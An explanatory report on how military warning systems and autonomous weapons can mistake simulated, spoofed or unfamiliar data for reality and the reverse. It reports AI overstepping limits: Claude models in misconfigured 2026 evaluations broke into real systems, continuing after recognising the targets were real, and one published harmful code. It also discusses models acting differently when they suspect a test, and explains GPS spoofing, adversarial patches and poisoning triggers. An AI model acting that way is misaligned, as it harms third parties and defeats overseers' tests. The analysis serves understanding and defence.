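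NORAD then gave the line check its own format, added software to compare each outgoing message with its source, and installed a display showing what it was sending. SAC told its duty officers that under most conditions they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements can be true, because starting a bomber's engines prematurely is still far short of sending it to attack. GAO added that false events had continued despite the repairs.

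### How forces keep exercise data apart

The strongest barrier is a separate network with no connection that could carry simulated data to live equipment. NORAD tests software this way at its test centre. But an exercise has to include the radars, operations centres and people that would be involved in real fighting, so someone has to reconfigure live systems for it and restore them afterwards.

The unit Smith describes has done this for missile warning since 1980. Its 18 members arrange about 150 test and exercise configurations a year, and they keep all participants on a conference call so that each knows what the others are doing. Smith, who wrote for the responsible wing's public affairs office, reports no incidents. Even if that is right, some risk may remain, because one slip per thousand configurations would cause an incident only about once in seven years.

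Where simulated and live data share a network, each message needs a label showing which it is. Link 16, the main tactical data link of NATO forces, has fields that mark a track as simulated or as part of an exercise. The receiver has little else to show whether a track is real, because data links distribute information that other units have already processed, as the handbook *Understanding Voice+Data Link Networking* explains.

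A label that marks data as simulated can fail in several places. The sender may not set it, or the receiver's software may ignore it. Simulators have used several protocols for Link 16 traffic, and a gateway that translates between two of them can drop the label if its programmers did not provide for it. Designers also have to choose how a receiver treats tracks without the label. If it treats them as real, one faulty simulator can start a false alarm, but if it treats them as part of the exercise, a real missile may get through.

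Software can also fail to separate simulated data from real data inside a single computer. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a new American warning radar was undergoing simulation tests on 5 March 1980, before it entered service. Two runs worked, but in the next one the radar's computer classed a simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD, where staff recognised the error immediately.

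The third barrier, a physical switch between test and live modes, failed the next day. During a test of the warning satellites, an operator at a ground station in Australia put the switch in the wrong position and sent test data out as real. Of the two Pentagon memos on the incident, one attributes the error to the operator and the other to a mistaken order from the station at Buckley in Colorado. The participants had known about the test for 72 hours, warning lights were on, and a voice line connected them, so they caught the error at once and no forces reacted.

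Four months earlier Brown had told Carter that the new rule on connecting the test computer had eliminated the possibility of another such incident. The rule did not cover either of the March errors, because the false data entered at a radar and at a satellite ground station. Such errors are also harder to disprove, since the false reports come from the sensors' own sites. In November, comparison with the sensors had shown that the data was false. In the satellite test, advance notice showed this instead, but a crew in combat would have no such notice.

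A switch also helps only if people know its position, as the order to ready the Patriot launchers near Karbala showed.

Modern training makes it harder to separate simulated data from real data because it deliberately mixes live and simulated forces. A pilot in a real aircraft may fly with a partner in a simulator on the ground, against enemy aircraft that exist only in a computer. Trainers call this live, virtual and constructive training. It saves fuel and lets crews practise against more enemies than any air force could spare the aircraft to imitate.

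In an exercise that mixes real aircraft with simulated enemies, the simulated enemies have to appear on the real aircraft's display, next to real traffic. Putting them on a separate network would defeat the purpose, so the system has to rely on data labels and the weapon's mode to keep real and simulated targets apart. Suppose a ship practises against ten simulated missiles while a real airliner passes nearby. The combat system has to treat the missiles as real when it tracks them, ranks them and recommends a shot, but as simulated when firing. It must never treat the airliner as part of the exercise. An autonomous weapon would have to make the same switch from treating the missiles as real to treating them as simulated, without a crew who remember that they are in an exercise.

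### When a real event looks like a drill

Staff who see many false warnings learn to doubt warnings. In 1979, American command posts held 1,544 routine conferences and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. None of these detections was an attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the people who had handled the June 1980 errors so well could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data.

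An enemy might also use an exercise as cover for an attack. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior Soviet intelligence, military and political figures feared this to varying degrees in 1983, when NATO held its autumn exercises. The other side may therefore suspect an attack even when an exercise has been announced. A later section covers the Soviet satellite false alarm of 1983.

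The danger in these cases is that people fail to respond to an attack. An AI system that makes the same mistake can instead carry out an attack, as several did in 2026.

### The misconfigured evaluations of 2026

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, tests how well its models can break into computers. In a typical test, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve secret text from another machine on a closed network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents in which the network was not closed.

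Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. The instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and had set no limits on where to look for the secret text. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that ran the tests, the models did have internet access, and neither company noticed. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins either.

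The three models involved saw different evidence that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target but found a real company with the same name. In all four, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company's systems were real. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It did not stop in any of the four runs, and it obtained login credentials and access to a database of real records.

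Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Early in the run, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be unacceptable. It then decided that the internet it could see was fake, partly because it did not recognise the genuine organisations that vouched for the security of its connections. It also took the year shown on the computers, 2026, as proof of staging. The true date probably looked invented because a model's training data end some time before people use it. When real systems began to install the code, the model took them for scripted parts of the exercise.

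The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. After the break-in, it found that the machine belonged to a cloud account with no connection to the test, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models did their assigned task under a false description of their surroundings. That reading is fair for the run that ended when the evidence changed, but it fits the four Opus runs less well, because the model had recognised the truth and carried on. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 went too far whatever it believed. The company has an interest in the milder reading, and it planned to give METR, an independent evaluator, access to all the transcripts.

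The instruction that everything was simulated caused much of the problem, because it changed how the models weighed all later evidence. Good tests contain realistic details, as Anthropic points out, so a realistic target is weak evidence that the situation is real. If a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation and then sees something three times as likely in the real world as in a good simulation, the odds drop only to 33 to 1. The model would have to see something a hundred times as likely in the real world to bring the odds down to about even.

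### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The Claude models wrongly judged that they were being tested, but models are often right. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues gave models transcripts from both tests and ordinary use and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and the human comparison group scored 92 per cent.

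Anthropic's six runs from 2026 are far too few to give a comparable rate, and they are not a random sample. In all six, the model considered at some point that it might be dealing with real systems, but it stopped for that reason in only one, so noticing the evidence was evidently not the main difficulty.

Evaluation awareness weakens a test if the system behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a system correctly refuses an unlawful target 99 per cent of the time when it suspects a test and 90 per cent otherwise, and that it suspects a test in 80 per cent of tests and 10 per cent of real operations. It would then refuse unlawful targets about 97 per cent of the time in tests but only about 91 per cent in real operations.

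errors in tests = 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

errors in operations = 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.1%

The system makes more than three times as many errors in use as the tests predict, and more tests of the same kind will not reveal the difference. More realistic tests would help by lowering the 80 per cent, but they would also make a realistic scene weaker evidence that the system is dealing with the real world.

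Something similar happens with people. The staff who caught the misplaced switch in 1980 had three days' notice of the test, so their quick reaction is weak evidence of how they would have done without warning.

These incidents are only partly comparable to weapons. They involved language-model agents, which read text, write out their reasoning and choose actions over many steps, and nobody was testing a weapon. A loitering munition that compares camera images with a target profile has no instructions describing its situation and no concept of a test. It may still perform differently on a battlefield than on a test range because the images differ, a problem shared by models trained on synthetic pictures, which a later section covers. The closest thing in today's weapons to a belief about being in a simulation is a mode setting. The evidence from Claude would apply more directly to a weapon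 system that used a language model to interpret orders or choose targets.

### Why the two errors are not equally dangerous

A system that mistakes a simulation for reality still has good reason to be careful. The officers in 1979 thought that millions of lives might depend on their answer, so they looked for evidence against the warning. But the mistake can still kill people, because a missile fired at a simulated target flies through real airspace. The Patriot missile fired at a false track near Karbala hit an aircraft.

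A system that takes reality for a simulation loses the reason for restraint, because destroying a simulated truck harms nobody and a test may reward the system for doing it quickly. This mistake is also harder for the system to correct than the reverse. In 1979, the display could be checked against sensors that had detected no missiles, but a system that assumes it is in a good simulation can explain almost any contrary evidence as part of the design.

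A weapon should therefore not decide whether to attack solely on which explanation is more likely. At odds of 33 to 1 in favour of a simulation, an attack still has about a 3 per cent chance of hitting something real, while holding fire in a simulation wastes at most a test run. A ship's gun facing an approaching missile has the opposite problem, because holding fire could lose the ship if the missile is real.

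Designers of both kinds of weapon can avoid relying on the system's own estimate. A crew can remove the live ammunition before simulated data enter the system, and the software can apply the same limits on targets in every mode. These measures make some training less realistic, and a warship on patrol cannot unload its missiles before every drill.

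## False data supplied by an enemy

Unlike the NORAD errors of 1979 and 1980, false data from an enemy is deliberate. The enemy chooses what the data contains and when it arrives, and can change it after an attempt fails. Peacetime reliability figures are therefore a poor guide to how a system will handle deception. Engineers may reasonably ignore a sensor fault that occurs on one flight in a million, but an enemy who learns how to cause that fault can cause it on every flight.

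### Satellite navigation

A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position by timing radio signals. Each satellite broadcasts where it is and when the signal left, and the receiver multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get a distance. The receiver's own clock is cheap and slightly wrong, which adds the same error to every distance. Engineers call the result a pseudorange:

measured range = true distance + c × clock error + noise

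Here c is the speed of light, about 300 metres per microsecond (a millionth of a second). The receiver has to find four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so it needs at least four satellites.

A delay common to all the signals does not move the position, because the receiver treats it as clock error. If one signal is late relative to the others, the receiver can make the distances fit only by moving its estimated position. With a relative delay of 10 microseconds, the distance to that satellite comes out too long by:

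300 metres per microsecond × 10 microseconds = 3,000 metres

The resulting position error is usually of similar size, though it depends on where the satellites are in the sky. A genuine signal takes roughly 70,000 microseconds to reach the ground, so the false delay is only about 1/7,000 of the travel time. A receiver that picks up more than four satellites can detect when one distance is inconsistent with the rest. A spoofer therefore has to imitate a set of signals that are all consistent with the same false position.

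For the munition in the earlier example, a position error of three kilometres shifts the square in which it may attack by the same distance. If the square moves parallel to one of its sides, 30 of its 100 square kilometres lie outside the area that the commander approved. The munition's log will show every attack inside the boundary, because it uses the same false position. The final dive is less affected, since the weapon then steers by its camera. An enemy may also interrupt the signal intermittently to withdraw the weapon's permission to fire, as a later section explains.

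Most public evidence of interference comes from ships and airliners. In June 2017, a captain's receiver placed him at an airport more than 30 kilometres away while he was off Novorossiysk, on the Black Sea, and about twenty ships nearby had similar trouble. Sweden's transport agency received 55 reports of interference with aircraft in 2023 and 733 in roughly the first eight months of 2025, mostly from around the Baltic. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the shipping analysts at Windward counted close to a thousand ships a day with disrupted positions in and around the Gulf.

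These counts show that interference is common, but they are a poor guide to how often it would mislead a weapon. Pilots report more cases once they have learned to recognise the problem. Windward relied on the positions that ships broadcast, which crews themselves sometimes falsify to hide a voyage. The counts also tend to combine jamming with spoofing, which is much harder for a weapon to detect.

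In a 2012 test at White Sands in New Mexico, a University of Texas team sent false signals to a small helicopter drone as it hovered. The autopilot calculated that the drone was rising and flew it towards the ground until a safety pilot took over.

### Defences against false positions

Armed forces use encrypted satellite signals that an enemy cannot generate without the key. Many cheap drones carry civilian receivers instead. The European Union's Galileo system has offered authenticated messages for such receivers since July 2025. The satellite attaches a code to its message and releases the key for checking it about 30 seconds later, too late for a forger to use. A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers about 1.5 kilometres before the key arrives.

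Authentication proves that a satellite generated the message, but not that the signal came directly from the satellite. If an enemy records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them, the authentication code remains valid but the arrival time changes, so the receiver, which uses arrival time to calculate distance, gets the wrong distance.

An inertial sensor offers a check that needs no outside signal. It measures the weapon's acceleration, from which software calculates how far the weapon has moved. A small constant error in the measured acceleration grows with the square of the time:

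position error = ½ × acceleration error × time²

If the sensor is wrong by 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the pull of gravity, the position is off by 18 metres after one minute and by 1,800 metres after ten. A sudden three-kilometre jump would stand out at either point. A gradual shift of a few hundred metres would stand out early in the flight but not after ten minutes, when the sensor's own error is larger. The munition in the example flies for an hour. Better inertial sensors drift far less, but they cost more than many drones.

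A weapon can also compare its camera images with stored pictures or maps of the ground. In *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare*, Wilson and Donnelly describe drones that navigate by landmarks and terrain when satellite signals fail, and a Russian loitering munition, the KUB-10M, that relies on its camera alone. They report no measurements of the accuracy of such navigation. It should work worst over water, snow or a city that bombing has changed since it was mapped. Such navigation also makes the weapon more dependent on its camera, which an enemy can deceive in other ways.

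### Decoys

A decoy supplies false data without tampering with the weapon's electronics. Its makers copy only what the enemy's sensors measure. An inflatable tank copies the outline of a real one for cameras, and a heater inside it imitates the warmth of an engine for thermal cameras. A corner reflector, made of three metal plates joined at right angles, sends radar pulses back to their source, so a small object can produce an echo as strong as a large vehicle's. However, a reflector on its own doesn't look like a tank to a camera, and a plain fabric tank returns little radar energy.

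Ukraine has used all of these, including wooden copies of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that, according to Ukrainian officials, the copies had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. If that is right, the decoys were well worth their cost, since each missile cost far more than a wooden launcher.

The figure can't be turned into a success rate because it leaves out how many decoys were in the field and how many the Russians saw and ignored. The officials also had an interest in making Russia doubt its own reports of destroyed launchers. An American diplomat told the newspaper that Russia had claimed to have destroyed more HIMARS than the United States had sent. That fits the story, but armies also exaggerate their successes when no decoys are involved. Russian drone crews had found the decoys and passed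 on their positions, so the episode shows that decoys can deceive people, but it is weak evidence about how an autonomous weapon would have judged them.

A decoy can be useful even if it often fails. Suppose ten army trucks are spread among thirty dummies, and a weapon's target profile matches nine of the trucks but only half of the dummies, or fifteen. A munition that dives on the first match it finds would hit a dummy about five times in eight.

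The main defence is to require agreement between different types of sensor, which a later section examines. This makes decoys more expensive but does not rule them out, because an enemy can put a heater and a reflector inside the same inflatable tank. Nobody has published figures from Ukraine on how many decoys a second sensor exposed. A decoy can also endanger bystanders, since the munition it attracts explodes where the decoy stands. The section on the law discusses whether such deception is lawful.

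### Patterns that mislead image recognisers

An adversarial pattern exploits how one trained model turns pixels into a score, whereas camouflage makes a truck look like its background to anyone. With a copy of the model, an attacker can calculate how each change of colour would raise or lower the score for "vehicle", and adjust a printed design step by step until the score falls. A person may still see a truck with a strange poster on its roof.

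These patterns work very well when researchers add them to pictures digitally. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested them on overhead pictures of cars, using a detector first published in 2018. A designed pattern on the roof cut the detector's accuracy from 56 to 6 on a standard 100-point scale. A random pattern of the same size cut it to 20, so covering the roof accounts for nearly three quarters of the loss. Woo and Lee attribute the loss mainly to the pattern's design. The detector's confidence gives their view more support, since it fell by 73 per cent with the designed pattern and by 29 per cent with the random one.

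A printed pattern is further constrained because the printer cannot reproduce every colour, the roof limits its size, and a camera high above blurs fine detail. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, built these limits into the design. They measured which colours their printer could produce and used only those. They stuck the printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each scene with and without the decal, in three kinds of light. They used the size of the models in the pictures to calculate the height from which a real vehicle would look the same.

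They took 24 pairs of pictures, of which 21 corresponded to heights covered by their simulations, between 19 and 63 metres. The detector found the vehicle in all 21 of the pictures without a decal, and the decal did not hide it once. No successes in 21 attempts does not mean that the true rate is zero. The highest rate p that the result leaves plausible at the usual 95 per cent level comes from:

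(1 − p)²¹ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 13.3%

The decal had worked in 12.1 per cent of comparable simulated pictures, so the experiment cannot show that printing weakened it. Even the 13.3 per cent upper limit is probably too low. The 21 pairs came from only seven arrangements of vehicle and camera, and if pictures of the same arrangement tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to seven attempts than to 21. With seven failures in seven attempts, any success rate up to about 35 per cent would be plausible. The one success came in a picture taken closer in, from a height below the simulated range.

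The simulations help to explain why such patterns work poorly when seen from the air. Against software that labels every pixel of a picture, the decal succeeded in 69 per cent of cases from 19 to 30 metres but in only 4 per cent from 50 to 63 metres. The same decal also had to work on every vehicle, at every height and in every position. When Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate pattern for each of 24 pictures, all 24 patterns succeeded, while the general decal succeeded in 42 per cent of the pictures. An enemy can rarely tailor a pattern in this way, because it rarely knows in advance exactly what picture a munition will take.

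Other physical tests had more success. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* describes a simpler test from 2025, in which the researchers filmed a person from an approaching car. The detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9 when they held a blank A4 sheet, but missed them entirely when the sheet carried the pattern. Woo and Lee also report results with real cars, filmed from about 40 and 60 metres, which their table credits to a 2022 experiment by Du and colleagues. Posters on the roof cut the detector's confidence to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level in a side street, and to between 21 and 75 per cent in a car park.

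In most of these tests, the attacker had access to the model. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) used publicly available models to design patterns that would hide stop signs and speed-limit signs, then tried them on four commercial car models whose software they could not inspect. The patterns had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and method, and worked reliably in the other two. The papers that introduced these methods had reported success rates averaging 52 per cent. An enemy who has never captured the weapon should therefore expect most patterns to fail, but cannot know which ones without a copy of the weapon to test them on.

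### Missed, misplaced and mislabelled objects

A pattern can make a recogniser miss an object, put it in the wrong place, or give it the wrong label. These errors have different consequences for a weapon, and some are harder to catch in the later steps before a strike.

Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, compared the first two errors in eleven models by digitally adding a pattern to the chest of a person in each picture. They counted a failure only if the model could still find the person when a plain grey square of the same size replaced the pattern. One conventional detector, YOLO11s, failed in 78 per cent of pictures, nearly always by reporting no person. Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about pictures in words, failed in 20 per cent, always by drawing its box in the wrong place, occasionally around the pattern.

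The same model can make a different kind of error in new surroundings. In pictures like those used to design the pattern, InternVL3-2B missed the person in 57 per cent and put the box around the person in the wrong place in 1 per cent. In street scenes filmed from a vehicle, it missed the person in 5 per cent and misplaced the box in 30 per cent. Liang and colleagues consider misplacement more dangerous, because a later stage can detect a missing box but may not be able to distinguish a misplaced box from a correct one.

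Every picture in the experiment contained one person, so an empty result was always wrong. Most stretches of road really are empty, so for a weapon searching a road, an empty result looks suspicious only if something the weapon was already tracking suddenly disappears, or if another sensor reports something there.

Software that follows a track can also catch a misplaced object if its position jumps, but it will have more trouble if the false position changes smoothly. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this using an umbrella with an adversarial pattern. Many camera drones follow a person by keeping the box around the person at a constant size on the screen. The pattern makes the box shrink, so the drone's software calculates that the person is moving away and flies the drone closer. The researchers captured or crashed commercial drones this way. They designed the pattern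 to keep the box consistent from one picture to the next, because some defences check for inconsistencies.

Neither experiment tested wrong labels. The usual example, which Americans for Responsible Innovation also gives, is tape on a stop sign that makes a recogniser report a speed limit. When only the label is wrong, the bounding box is in the right place and moves as it should, so a check on the track finds no error. Only other evidence about the object can contradict the label, such as a radar echo too large for the vehicle that the camera reports. A wrong label is also the error most likely to kill the wrong people, because a weapon that labels an ambulance as an army truck attacks it, whereas failing to detect a truck makes the weapon hold its fire.

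Memory makes some deceptions harder and others easier. Wang and colleagues found that commercial cars commonly remember a sign, once detected, until they have passed it. Suppose the camera takes 20 separate looks at a sign. A pattern that hides the sign in 90 per cent of looks has to work every time, while a false sign that deceives the camera in only 10 per cent has to work just once:

hiding a real sign: 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

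showing a false sign: 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Successive looks at the same scene are not really independent, so the true gap is smaller. An enemy would struggle to hide a truck from a weapon that stored every match in the same way, but could easily give it a false target. Designers could require several matches in a row before the weapon attacks, but that would make hiding easier again.

Developers can also train a recogniser on deceptive pictures, which is called adversarial training. It helps, but by 2024 the best models on a standard test still classified only about 74 per cent of small photographs correctly under attack, compared with about 94 per cent of unaltered ones. That test uses faint changes across the whole picture, so it is only a rough guide to how well the training works against printed patterns. Other defences search the picture for a suspicious patch and remove it. Shrestha and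 colleagues did not test any of these, but they suspect that decals with few colours and little fine detail may be harder to find than the patterns developers usually use to test such defences.

### Poisoned training data

An enemy can also interfere long before the battle by altering the data used to train a model, which is known as data poisoning. The enemy needs access to the training images or their labels, but does not have to place anything on the battlefield except perhaps something to trigger the fault. Every weapon that uses the model has the fault, and replacing the sensors does not fix it.

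Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that a poisoned model could consistently mistake civilian vehicles for military ones, and that nobody could detect this while the model was in use. Such a broad fault should show up earlier, when developers test the model on pictures from a separate, trusted source. A hidden trigger is harder to find. The attacker adds training pictures that contain a particular mark and carry a false label, so the model learns to give that label whenever the mark appears. It otherwise works normally, so it passes ordinary tests, which do not contain the mark.

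Laboratory work suggests that an enemy may need little data to poison a model's training. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger in language models of very different sizes. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and the result may not carry over to image recognisers.

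The best evidence of data poisoning outside the laboratory comes from spam filtering. Google reported that between late 2017 and early 2018 spammers made at least four large attempts to mislead its email filter by marking great numbers of spam messages as legitimate. There is no well-documented public case of a weapon whose training data was poisoned. This is only slightly reassuring, because armies keep such failures secret and a well-hidden trigger might never be discovered.

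Developers can reduce the risk by recording where each picture came from and who labelled it. This works less well with pictures from a war, because the enemy partly controls what appears in them. Even if nobody has broken into a computer, analysts who label a wooden rocket launcher as real train the next model to attack wooden launchers.

### Whether machines are easier to deceive than people

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that people must stay involved because they can recognise adversarial attacks that algorithms miss. The group takes this claim from an essay by the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a military research body in Germany, and offers no measurement of its own. The claim is plausible for printed patterns, because designers use a model's scores to calculate them, and a driver can still recognise a stop sign with tape on it.

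The claim is much weaker for decoys, which armies developed to deceive people. The Russian crews who reported wooden launchers in 2022 were watching them on video. A machine that combined the video with radar and a thermal camera might have done better, or it might have matched the decoys' outline to a real launcher's and attacked. None of the experiments above tested people and a recogniser on the same decoys, so they don't show which is easier to fool.

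Whether a person can detect false navigation signals depends on what else they can see. The captain in the Black Sea could see that his ship was not at an airport, where the signals placed it. A supervisor tracking a munition on a distant screen sees the same false position that the munition uses, and has no direct view of its surroundings to check that position against.

Every copy of a model responds to the same picture in the same way, so an enemy who captures one weapon can privately test thousands of patterns to find the one that fools it best, then use that pattern against all the others. Xie and colleagues assume that an attacker can buy the same drone and take its software apart. Human crews are less vulnerable to this because they differ from one another and talk about the tricks they have seen. A pattern that works once against a model will probably keep working until the army updates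 the model.

A person is less likely than software to be fooled by a printed pattern, but only if they can see the image. A supervisor who sees a truck with a strange poster on its roof may well become suspicious, but would have no reason to if the screen showed only a symbol and the word "tractor".

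## Target recognition outside its training data

A recogniser can fail without any decoy or adversarial pattern. It may fail because of fresh snow, or because the camera looks straight down when the training pictures were taken at an angle. Developers usually train a recogniser on part of a collection of pictures and test it on the rest, so the score measures how well it handles similar pictures. In war the pictures soon change, because armies move to new terrain, repaint their vehicles and use equipment of which the other side has few photographs. This difference between the statistics of the training data and those of the data met in use is called distribution shift.

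### Three kinds of distribution shift

Here, x is a picture and y is its correct label, such as "army truck". P(x) describes how often each picture turns up, and P(y) describes how common each type of object is. P(y | x) is the probability that a label is correct for a given picture, and P(x | y) describes what objects of a given type look like.

In covariate shift, different pictures turn up, but the correct label for any one picture stays the same:

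P(x) in training ≠ P(x) in use, while P(y | x) does not change

Snow turns most of the pixels around a tank white without changing the correct label, which is an example of covariate shift. Mistaken inputs caused by problems inside the weapon can also reach the recogniser as covariate shifts. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists blurred cameras, sensor mountings that have begun to vibrate, and software that mixes up Celsius and Fahrenheit.

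In label shift, each type of object looks the same as before, but the mix of types is different:

P(y) in training ≠ P(y) in use, while P(x | y) does not change

The target profile from the opening section matches 90 per cent of enemy army trucks and 2 per cent of other vehicles. If developers test it on equal numbers of each, about 98 per cent of its matches are correct. On a road where only 10 vehicles in 1,000 are enemy army trucks, about 31 per cent are correct. The profile's match rates are the same in both cases, but anyone who relies on the 98 per cent figure will greatly overestimate how many matches on that road are correct.

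In concept shift, the same picture needs a different label:

P(y | x) in training ≠ P(y | x) in use

The correct label for a vehicle or building can change after a recogniser is trained, as when an army takes over civilian lorries or captures enemy tanks and uses them itself. In February 2026 an American missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 168 people. According to Air Force Times, the school had stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated them some time between 2013 and 2016. Sources told CNN that the coordinates came from outdated intelligence, so the strike is not evidence of a recogniser's failure. But a recogniser that had learned to label the old compound as military could have made the same mistake, and a sharper camera would not necessarily have corrected it.

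*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) groups concept shift with the appearance of entirely new types of object. Its example is a model trained to distinguish cats from dogs that is then shown a fox. The model can't give a correct answer, however clear the picture is.

Real campaigns usually combine several shifts from the training data. A recogniser moved from Afghanistan to Ukraine in early 2022 would have encountered snow, far more tanks, and wrecked tanks without turrets, all within a few weeks.

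### Why a recogniser can be confident about an unknown object

A typical classifier gives each class it knows a raw score, which tends to be higher the more the picture resembles that class's training pictures. It then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of a class = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all known classes

Suppose a model knows only tanks, army trucks and cars. For a clear picture of a tank, its scores for the three classes are 12, 8 and 7, so the probability of "tank" is:

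e¹² ÷ (e¹² + e⁸ + e⁷) ≈ 97.6%

The camera then sees a combine harvester, which resembles none of the three very much. The scores are 5, 1 and 0:

e⁵ ÷ (e⁵ + e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 97.6%

The results are the same because the formula depends only on the gaps between the scores. The harvester is a poor match for a tank but a much poorer match for a truck or a car. The 97.6 per cent is the model's probability that the object is a tank, assuming it is one of the three, and a display that shows "tank, 97.6%" leaves out that assumption.

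Training tends to widen the gaps because it rewards the model for giving the right label a probability close to 1, even after the model has learned to label every training picture correctly. No training picture shows a harvester, so the model isn't trained to be less confident about one. In 2019 Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that a very common type of neural network gives a confidence close to 100 per cent to almost any input that is far enough from its training data. The proof is only a rough guide to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum and a camera therefore cannot produce inputs arbitrarily far from the training data.

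Designers can add a "none of these" class. This works for objects similar to the examples they include, but they cannot collect pictures of everything else in the world. Many detectors score each class separately and can return no detection, so they don't have to assign every object to a class. They can still give a harvester a high score for "tank" if it shares the features they use to identify tanks.

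A recognition system can also classify an unfamiliar object as harmless. In September 2026 the American firm Ornadyne flew a small drone with flapping wings at an Air Force event in California. The company says that other firms' sensors classified it as a bird (The Vanguard USA, *Ornadyne bird-like O1 drone fools sensors at Edwards*, 2026). No government evaluator has confirmed this, but it is plausible because designers tune counter-drone sensors to ignore birds, which otherwise cause many false alarms.

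### The US Air Force test described in 2021

The best-known military example is an experimental Air Force target recogniser. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports an account of it by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer. The recogniser did well on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time. Simpson said it was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

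If a model is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are correct. This recogniser would have got about 75 of every 100 wrong instead of 10. A rule of "attack only above 80 per cent confidence" might have given a commander almost no protection.

Simpson blamed training pictures taken from too few viewpoints. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles had all changed, so the result does not show which change caused the poor performance. He did not say how many pictures the test used, and "maybe about 25 percent" was his own rough figure. One result from an experimental program five years ago is weak evidence of how accurate current models are, but training on too few viewpoints can affect a new model just as easily.

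A demonstration in October 2020 had already shown a similar problem. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a sensor company's video in which an algorithm meant to distinguish military from civilian vehicles marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote about such failures for the UN's disarmament research institute, distinguishes errors that turn up in testing from those that do not. Soldiers who know that a camera confuses trees with people can watch for that error, but they cannot watch for one that nobody has seen yet, such as an infrared sensor mistaking a cluster of radiators for people.

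### Project Maven in new terrain

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically. Every American combatant command now uses the system it grew into, the Maven Smart System, which combines many kinds of intelligence. It helps people choose targets and is not an autonomous weapon, but its recognition software does the same job as the software in one.

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, told The Wire China that recognisers which had become good enough in desert conditions fell to 30 per cent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of her book, gives the earlier success rate in Afghanistan as 70 per cent.

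In Ukraine in 2022, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The models performed poorly with snow and with tanks, and could not distinguish a working tank from one that had lost its turret. The Americans collected new satellite pictures, including some of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and had the suppliers retrain the models, after which scores began to recover.

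Manson's accounts differ slightly on how quickly this happened. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she describes officers phoning Microsoft and Amazon to have the models retrained overnight, but she told The Wire China that the recovery "took time". Both can be true, since one round of training may take a night and a usable model may need many rounds. Labelling is also slow, since a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled pictures, according to the review of her book.

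Images of tanks in a column on a road are a narrow sample, and a model trained on them can still miss a tank under trees. A model is most likely to be working outside its training data in the opening weeks of a war, which may also be when commanders most want speed.

Maven was about 60 per cent accurate overall, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Air Force Times repeats these figures but gives none for analysts in the same conditions, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to the model and how much to images that anyone would struggle to read.

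None of these accounts defines accuracy, which matters for a weapon because two very different models could both be described as 60 per cent accurate. One finds 60 of 100 tanks and labels nothing else as a tank, so it misses 40 targets. The other finds all 100 but also labels about 67 other things as tanks, so only 60 per cent of its detections are right. The second model would be far more dangerous without a person to check its results.

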